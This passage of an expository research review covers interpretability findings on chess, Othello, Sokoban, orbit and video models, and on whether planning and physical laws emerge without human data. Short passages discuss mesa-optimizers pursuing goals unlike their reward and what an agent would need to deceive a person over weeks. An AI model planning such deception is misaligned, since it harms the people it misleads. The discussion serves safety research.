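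The concepts also helped to explain AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning. In the revised version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted a simple formula that estimated the network's forecast from the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights had settled close to the values in chess manuals, where a queen is worth nine pawns. Of the broader concepts, the count of material influenced the forecast early, and human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first. King safety, threats and mobility became important only at around 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between saved versions of the network before seeing these results. He thought that the 16,000-step version had a crude grasp of what pieces are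 worth, and that the 64,000-step version differed from the 32,000-step version mainly in understanding king safety better.

Some concepts were hard to recover, and disproportionately many involved pawns. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method may be at fault, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece, and a probe that can use only a few numbers may miss information spread over many squares.

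In other cases AlphaZero seems to have moved away from the human formula. Stockfish's measures of threats and material became harder to read from the later layers as AlphaZero got stronger. The largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's overall score also included 12 cases where it favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because its search will follow them to the end, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does.

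### Openings

AlphaZero's choice of openings changed during training in a different order from human fashions, which is some evidence against there being one natural route to understanding chess. McGrath and colleagues compared the two using entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is larger when the choice is spread over more moves. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them nearly equal probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. By the end of training this had fallen to an average of 2.86 bits, about the same as an even choice among seven moves. Human choices became more varied over time. In the surviving games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had reached 1.87 bits, similar to an even choice among three or four moves.

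The comparison is loose. The early human record consists of 135 games, mostly by fairly skilled players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes games it played as a beginner. The randomness in its training games also gives every move some chance of being played.

AlphaZero settled on many of the openings that people prefer. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability it gave to four standard replies to the advance of the king's pawn rose from 20% to 80%. But when two moves are about equally good, the choice between them can depend on chance. Many experts consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening equally sound. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of 86% or more, and the other two gave the alternative 89% or more. The runs differed only in their random seed, so someone who examined just one of them might have wrongly concluded that the reply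 it favored was better.

### Concepts that people did not have

McGrath and colleagues mostly tested for concepts that they already had, while Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They first gave the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set they calculated the rank of the network's activity, the number of independent directions in which it varies. In one late layer the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The ranks of the positions themselves were nearly equal, at 728 and 730.

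Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games do not. But this is weak evidence about what people know, because the network learned from its own games and may simply encode familiar kinds of position in more detail.

Their method of finding particular concepts assumes that when the search prefers one line of play to another, there is often a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. For a given position, they compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a vector *v* such that

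*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ is the activity along a rejected one. Many vectors can satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. To favour concepts that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, disagreed about the best move.

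Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They collected further positions that fitted the vector and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. If the vector stands for something general, this student should improve on the positions it has not seen, and by more than a student that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
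- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions of activity in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then studied some of the remaining concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, looked through AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

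All four players improved. One went from 0 correct answers out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth, who had 16 puzzles in the first round, went from 6 to 7. Of the 13 concepts in the study, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

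Seeing a dozen strange solutions may have made the grandmasters readier to consider strange moves in general, rather than teaching them the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players at this level are less prone to this effect. They had compared their artificial students with others that practised on random positions, but the human study had no comparison group. The study also does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded any concepts that an artificial student could not learn from a few examples.

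Schut and colleagues also describe human habits that self-play did not reproduce. AlphaZero gave less weight to material than the grandmasters did and switched more readily between the two sides of the board. They suggest that people rely on rules of thumb, choose safe moves because their time and energy are limited, and sometimes complicate a game in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. A program that assumes perfect play from its opponent gains nothing by setting such traps.

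### A board that the model never sees

AlphaZero's network receives the board as input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network would learn to represent a board it never receives. They used Othello, where two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the current board.

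The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the data did not indicate which squares were adjacent. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. It had not just memorised games. When the researchers removed all training games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still 0.02%.

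Li and colleagues used a small neural network as a probe to recover the state of each square on the board (black, white or empty) from the model's activity. Its error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, but linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the model classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe that used the model's categories was right 99.6% of the time.

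Causal interventions showed that the model uses this information. Li and colleagues altered its activity so that the probe's output for one disc changed colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a vector for "mine" or "yours".

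Othello-GPT might have learned many local rules instead of a single model of the board. Each rule could work out one square from a few nearby moves or pick out legal moves in a common type of position. If the rules were good enough, a probe that combined their results would still recover the right board. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this. From about the middle of the game, the model more and more often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But changing the encoded board at that stage still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the model probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

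This dispute matters for how well the model would cope with unusual positions, but less for where its knowledge came from. Whether it learned one board model or hundreds of local rules, it learned them from random games that contain no human decisions. Li and colleagues also trained a second copy on about 110,000 championship games and measured which squares affected each model's predictions. For the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made a move legal. For the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some of the experts' strategy. In this small case, a model could learn the board without human games but apparently needed them to learn strategy.

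*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. The original result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one network, though all seven models are transformers and may have trained on similar text beforehand.

### What the controls rule out

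A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned, because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input. In Othello, guessing that every square is empty is wrong 47% of the time, but a probe on an untrained network was wrong only about 26% of the time. A probe on the trained network was wrong 1.7% of the time, so only the drop from 26% to 1.7% can be attributed to training. McGrath and colleagues made the same comparison for chess, and also trained some probes directly on the input and others to predict random values. The probes for random values failed, so the method does not find concepts in everything. Simple piece counts were easy to read from the input, so finding them inside AlphaZero is not evidence that it learned them.

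These controls show that the input, the network's design and the probe cannot fully explain the results. But the network may still represent something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. The chess positions all came from human games, in which an exposed king, for example, may tend to occur with other features that a probe could use instead. Interventions can also help here. In the earlier version of their paper, Schut and colleagues took puzzles that people had sorted by strategic theme, found a vector for each theme, and strengthened it in AlphaZero's activity. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, especially when the vector was good. This suggests that at least some human concepts affect how it plays.

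No control can reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs because people describe the board that way, so they missed the simpler code the model was using. McGrath and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by splitting each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without using a list of concepts. They recognised some patterns, such as a count of how many enemy pieces could reach each square, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. So nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's knowledge has a human counterpart. The list of concepts taken from Stockfish also made a match more likely, since Stockfish's developers presumably kept the formulas that helped it win, and another strong player is likely to find the same things useful.

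### Chess as a human invention

AlphaZero and human players have little in common except the game, so their agreement about the value of a queen most likely comes from the rules of chess. A queen is worth more than a knight because it can reach more squares, and the king needs protection because losing it ends the game. People wrote those rules, and they also gave AlphaZero a separate grid for each type of piece, so it did not have to discover that bishops and knights are different.

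Systems that learn chess therefore converge on these concepts, but not every capable learner would, since a program that learned only Go would not need a concept of king safety.

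## Does planning appear without examples of planning?

AlphaZero looks many moves ahead using a search program that people wrote, so its success does not show that a learner can work out how to plan. Language models don't show this either, because people write down so many recipes, itineraries and strategies that a model could have learned planning from them. A better test is an agent that has no built-in search program, has never observed anyone planning, and receives rewards only for results.

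In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent, which isn't given a model of its environment. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions on that basis. Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually require an explicit model of the environment, which would have excluded this agent. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, a chess player who attacks two pieces at once because the pattern looks familiar isn't planning, even if the move turns out well. Good play is therefore not enough to show planning, and researchers have to examine what happens inside the network.

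### The Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 more for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

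The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, so it carries internal activity over from one step to the next. Each of its three layers is a grid with one cell per square of the board, and each cell holds 32 numbers. Before each move, the network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, in which each cell updates its numbers using its own state and its neighbours' states. The network is also model-free, meaning that no part of it is designed to predict how the board will change. After 250 million steps of trial and error, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before.

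The agent solved more levels when the experimenters made it stand still for the first few steps. The effect was largest in 200 levels they built as traps. In each, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target cuts off another box at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels when it could move at once, but most of them after a forced wait. Waiting provides no new information about the board, so the network must have used the extra ticks to compute something. This might have been a plan or a set of complicated rules of thumb that take several ticks to settle.

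### Reading the plan from the network

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and they trained probes for two concepts. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either concept has the value "never" if the agent will not take that action. Both describe the agent's future actions rather than the current board.

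Each probe used only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer, yet it predicted these values much better than a probe that used the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square. Probes for a list of the agent's next ten actions did only slightly better than the baseline, although they had 64 times as many parameters. The plan therefore seems to be organised more by square than by the order of actions.

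When the researchers drew these arrows for the whole board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the route first took a box down a short corridor, where the agent would have blocked its own way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. Across 1,000 levels, the predictions became steadily more accurate while the agent stood still for 15 extra ticks.

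This is good evidence that the agent forms plans, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. The researchers built the example levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and the agent might replace a bad route with a better one without predicting the consequences.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels, the agent had to walk the long route, and in another it had to push a box along it. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size.

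| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked fairly often in some cases, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it, though results varied widely between vectors. In the trap levels, adding arrows for the right plan let the agent solve puzzles that it otherwise solved only after a wait. This result is harder to explain as the effect of disturbance alone, because a random disturbance is much less likely to produce a correct solution than to spoil one.

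The agent's training history supports the same conclusion. Over the first 50 million steps, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes began to find the two concepts.

### How the search works

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another DRC network trained on Sokoban. They found that 59 of its 96 channels (each of which holds one number for every square of the board) store parts of the planned routes. A high value in a "down" channel at a square means that a box there will go down. When they erased these channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

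The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Activity appears next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each route a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines and add turns more weakly.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route that leads to a dead end and cancel it, so that an alternative can take over.
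4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

The weights that extend a route encode what each move does, such as that pushing a box right moves it one square right. So the network has learned part of a model of its environment, although nobody built one in. The spread of negative values is also evidence that the network evaluates routes, because it shows that the network drops a route because of where it leads. The pictures of changing routes could not show this. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same machinery in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

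Computer scientists call this method bidirectional search. The agent had no description of it, and most planning programs in reinforcement learning search only forward, so the best explanation is that the agent learned the method because it suits the puzzle. Planning is therefore a convergent trait, at least for Sokoban.

The agent's planning does not exactly match its reward. Training penalised every step, but the values along a route don't fall as the route gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, but only because the shorter one connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it take a longer route. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The worry about mesa-optimizers is that such a goal could differ from the one that training rewarded. The difference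 in this agent is harmless, but it arose without any human text.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search program, as AlphaZero does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability. Its top choices are good enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It could play this well by looking ahead or by having learned a very large number of rules of thumb.

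The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller version does not. They numbered both players' moves in one sequence, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's follow-up. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine what information it stores for each square.

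They first made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the original position through Leela while replacing the activity on one square with activity from the altered position. In layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move would land cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 13% on average. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, even the most important of the other squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

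Jenner and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that carry this information. One attention head in layer 12 often links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this link reduced the odds of the correct move at least as much as a fall in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Other heads follow how a particular type of piece moves. When the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where a rook would land on the third move, the correct move usually became much less likely. This makes sense if the network works out what the rook could do from that square.

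A probe could identify the third move from the network's activity 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

The results come from difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it had considered both. Cruz also found signs that the network represents the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe for the seventh was not very accurate. The head in layer 12 mattered much more in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than in others.

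In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways. Leela therefore seems to consider several lines of play at once, but nobody has described its method as completely as Taufeeque and colleagues described the Sokoban network's.

### Correct solutions that the network overrides

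A network can find the right plan without following it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing stage to the activity after each earlier layer to see what move the network would make if it stopped there. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the network output a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

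The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found that the network still looked ahead in these positions. A probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 97% of the puzzles it failed, Leela forecast a better result after the correct move than after the move it chose.

Most of the winning moves were checks or captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved giving up material. The network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to "safety priors", a learned preference for cautious chess, such as protecting the king and limiting the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, but the last few layers shifted towards caution.

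To test this explanation, the researchers found a direction in the network's activity that makes it favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activity the opposite way, just before the last layer, and the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000, it solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less. However, with the change, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore work partly by making the network play more boldly, and not just by letting it output answers that it had already found.

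Training did not reward this excess caution. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search program that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its weight to the correct move. Training probably never included these positions. Giving up a queen is usually a mistake, so a habit of avoiding it helps on average but hurts in the rare positions where the sacrifice wins.

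Leela learned both look-ahead and caution from games it played against itself. A learned method and a learned habit can therefore conflict inside one system with no human text involved. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which late layers override a correct answer, for instance in favour of one that pleases the user. The conflict alone is not evidence that such a model picked up the habit from people. The chess result also means that a model may not act on a planning mechanism that researchers find in it, and may fail a test even though it has computed the answer.

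Such a habit might be harder to remove from a language model. Given enough time, Leela's search program finds the right move despite the network's caution. When developers train a language model to reason, they typically have it write several complete attempts at a problem and reward the ones that reach the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues argue that if a habit keeps correct attempts from appearing, there is nothing to reward and the habit remains. If they are right, habits inherited from human text could limit which plans a model later discovers through trial and error, though the researchers have not tested this.

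### How much the designs favoured planning

People designed both of these networks, and some of their choices made planning easier to learn. The DRC network has a cell for every square, and each cell exchanges information mainly with its neighbours, which helps it draw a route one square at a time. The repeated ticks also give the network time to improve a plan before acting.

Bush and colleagues tested how much of this was necessary. A DRC network with nine layers and one tick per move solved 94.2% of new levels, and one with a single layer and nine ticks solved 84.9%. Both represented the two concepts, and the researchers could steer both networks. They also found preliminary signs of the same kind of planning in a ResNet, a common type of network without recurrent connections. Its plans seemed to improve from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. The extra ticks are therefore not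 essential, but all these networks still had a grid that matched the board. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Leela had more help because its input specifies which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, so it did not have to learn the geometry of chess. The network scores each move using only its final activity at the squares where the move starts and ends, which may explain why information about future moves is concentrated at particular squares.

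The training targets are a more serious complication. Like AlphaZero's network, the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to predict a search program's preferences, in this case from games that an earlier Leela network had played. It never received the search's intermediate steps, so it could not copy the procedure directly. But it did learn from an enormous number of examples of the results of planning, although they came from a program and not from human players. The Sokoban agent had no search program to imitate and no record of anyone's moves, so it is much better evidence that planning can arise from reward alone.

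Sokoban also favours planning, because an agent that doesn't look ahead soon gets a box permanently stuck. In a game where every mistake could be undone, quick reactions might work just as well, and the same network might not learn anything like search.

### Planning about boxes and planning about people

The Sokoban agent can see the whole board, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. It chooses among four directions, has at most 120 steps per level, and practised on 900,000 levels with the same rules. Its plans can extend over many moves, but each part of a plan concerns only where the agent or a box will go next.

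Chess adds an opponent, but the opponent has no private information about the position, and its interests are exactly opposed to Leela's. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that the square where the opponent's reply would land had much direct effect on Leela's choice, unless one of Leela's own moves would also land there. Probes could recover some information about the replies from the network, but the experiments provide no evidence that it represents what an opponent believes or might fail to notice.

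An agent that set out to mislead someone over several weeks would need to do much more. It would have to estimate what the person knows and wants, and predict how they would react to things it had not yet said. Unlike a box, the person might respond to the plan itself by becoming suspicious or asking someone else, and the agent would have to allow for that. It would have few opportunities to practise, and the outcome might not make clear which step had gone wrong.

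Language models have extensive information about people, nearly all of it from human writing. It is less clear how far ahead they plan when they don't write out their reasoning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text, and found that how far ahead they planned depended on the task. The models kept some unused information about correct continuations, but their predictions relied most on recent computations. A language model that planned to deceive a person might combine planning, which other systems can learn from reward alone, with knowledge of people that it got from text.

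## Do models trained on physical data recover the laws and maps that people use?

Unlike chess pieces, planets and falling objects don't follow rules that people wrote. If a network trained only on physical data arrived at Newton's law of gravitation, the law would seem less like one convenient human way of describing motion and more like something any capable learner would find.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

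Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The model received only positions at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict the next position. Its squared error when forecasting an orbit 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed still.

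Good forecasts don't require Newton's law, however. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the fact that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / d²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and d is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, so Vafa and colleagues tested the network on a new problem.

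### The inductive bias probe

When a few examples leave several generalisations open, a learner will favour some over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends only on the system's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that has learned this should also rely on the state when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues tested for this as follows:

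1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state. For orbits, they used weighted sums of the numbers that describe it.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further, to predict this quantity from 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for orbits outside those examples.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities, and measure how closely the predictions for one input match those for another.
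5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

In the simplest version, there are a limited number of states and the answer is always yes or no. The probe then gives two scores:

Respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always output "yes" would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it, so a result is good only if both scores are high.

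The orbit network did badly on the version of the probe for continuous quantities, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force. To describe its answers, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got a different formula for each.

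| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(d − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/d + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(d + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance. The formulas' exact forms probably mean little, because the search could only combine a few operations, such as sines and exponentials. But the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the answers came from the oracle, so the search wasn't the problem.

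Language models that can state Newton's law because they learned it from text can also fail to apply it to unlabelled data. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor.

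### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights frozen and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activity. Across 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw input. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated with the true force at only 0.05. Speed and distance had also become harder to read from the network's activity, but mass had not. The fine-tuning data included only one value for the star's mass, and Internò and colleagues think such narrow data encouraged the network to drop information that the fine-tuning task didn't require.

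Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, which every network predicted badly, a probe for energy on the frozen network reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

The frozen probe is therefore a fairer test of what was in the orbit network, but 0.91 is weak evidence for an inverse-square law in particular. Many quantities that shrink with distance would correlate strongly with the force, and a network has to represent something like distance to predict an orbit. The symbolic regression that Internò and colleagues ran on their probe found a 1/d² term, but also a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass.

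A network can score low on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something reusable. Vafa and colleagues also tested transformers on the board game Othello. Training on game records did not improve the transformers' scores for respecting or distinguishing the state of the board, but it raised their accuracy on a new task, judging which colour had more discs, from 75% to 96%.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

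*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for training choices that would produce a Newtonian model. It first identified a problem with the rounded coordinates. The network treats each of the 7,000 values as a separate token, so it starts training with no information about which values are close together. Even after training, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token's embedding with an *r*² of only 0.86. Without a good map of space, the network would struggle to calculate distances and their squares.

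Liu and colleagues therefore used unrounded coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle small errors in its own forecasts. The forecasts improved, but the network still did not represent force precisely. Its representations depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (*r*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

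A standard approximation shows why two positions favour force. If **x**(t) is the planet's position and **a**(t) its acceleration, then over a short interval Δt

**x**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**x**(t) − **x**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends the path towards the star. A network given only two positions can easily compute the straight-line part, so it mostly has to learn the bend, which the force causes. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

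People use both Kepler's and Newton's laws. The network with the longer history converged on Kepler's, and like Kepler it started from a long record of past positions. The evidence that models arrive at Newton's law on their own is much weaker, because Liu and colleagues limited the network to two past positions knowing that Newton's equations need only two. This limit also made the forecasts worse, so a learner trained only for accuracy and able to choose how much history to use would have kept Kepler's ellipses.

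Adding more physics to a model's training improves its forecasts but doesn't reliably produce Newton's law. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as positions. Over five training runs, this reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. They also fine-tuned nine versions of the network on 25 force values per orbit. The version that best predicted the force's direction used positions relative to the star and was also trained on how its own representation of a planet changes over time. On a scale where 1 means that every predicted force points the right way, it averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. That comparison is based on one training run of each network.

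### Intuitive physics from video

Nearly everyone expects a ball that rolls behind a screen to still be there. Psychologists study such expectations in babies with the violation-of-expectation test. They show a baby a possible event and an impossible one and measure, for example, which the baby looks at for longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test for V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos.

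One part of V-JEPA, the encoder, turns video into a representation, and another part predicts the representation of the hidden region from that of the visible one. Because V-JEPA doesn't have to fill in the missing pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable fine detail. In the test, V-JEPA receives the first few frames and predicts the representation of the next ones. Its "surprise" is the distance between this prediction and the representation of the frames that actually follow. It passes if the surprise is greater for the impossible video than for an otherwise matching possible one, so guessing would score 50%.

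V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real ones. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with the language models is not quite fair, because they have no surprise score and the researchers had to ask them in words which video was impossible. Both language models are also old now.

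Five smaller versions of V-JEPA, trained only on tutorial videos, averaged 86% on IntPhys's tests of object permanence (objects continue to exist when hidden), compared with 51% for untrained networks. They did about as well on continuity (objects don't jump from place to place) and shape constancy (objects keep their shape). On GRASP, they scored 98% for support (objects fall if nothing holds them up), but untrained networks scored 58%, so some of the videos testing support must contain clues unrelated to physics.

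The networks showed no significant gain over untrained ones on three principles:

- **Colour constancy:** objects don't suddenly change colour.
- **Solidity:** objects don't pass through one another.
- **Collision:** an object moves when a similar one hits it.

V-JEPA showed a clear gain on the gravity tests in GRASP but none on those in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab tests of gravity and solidity depend on an earlier scene that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA did badly on collisions partly because they are uncommon in the training videos.

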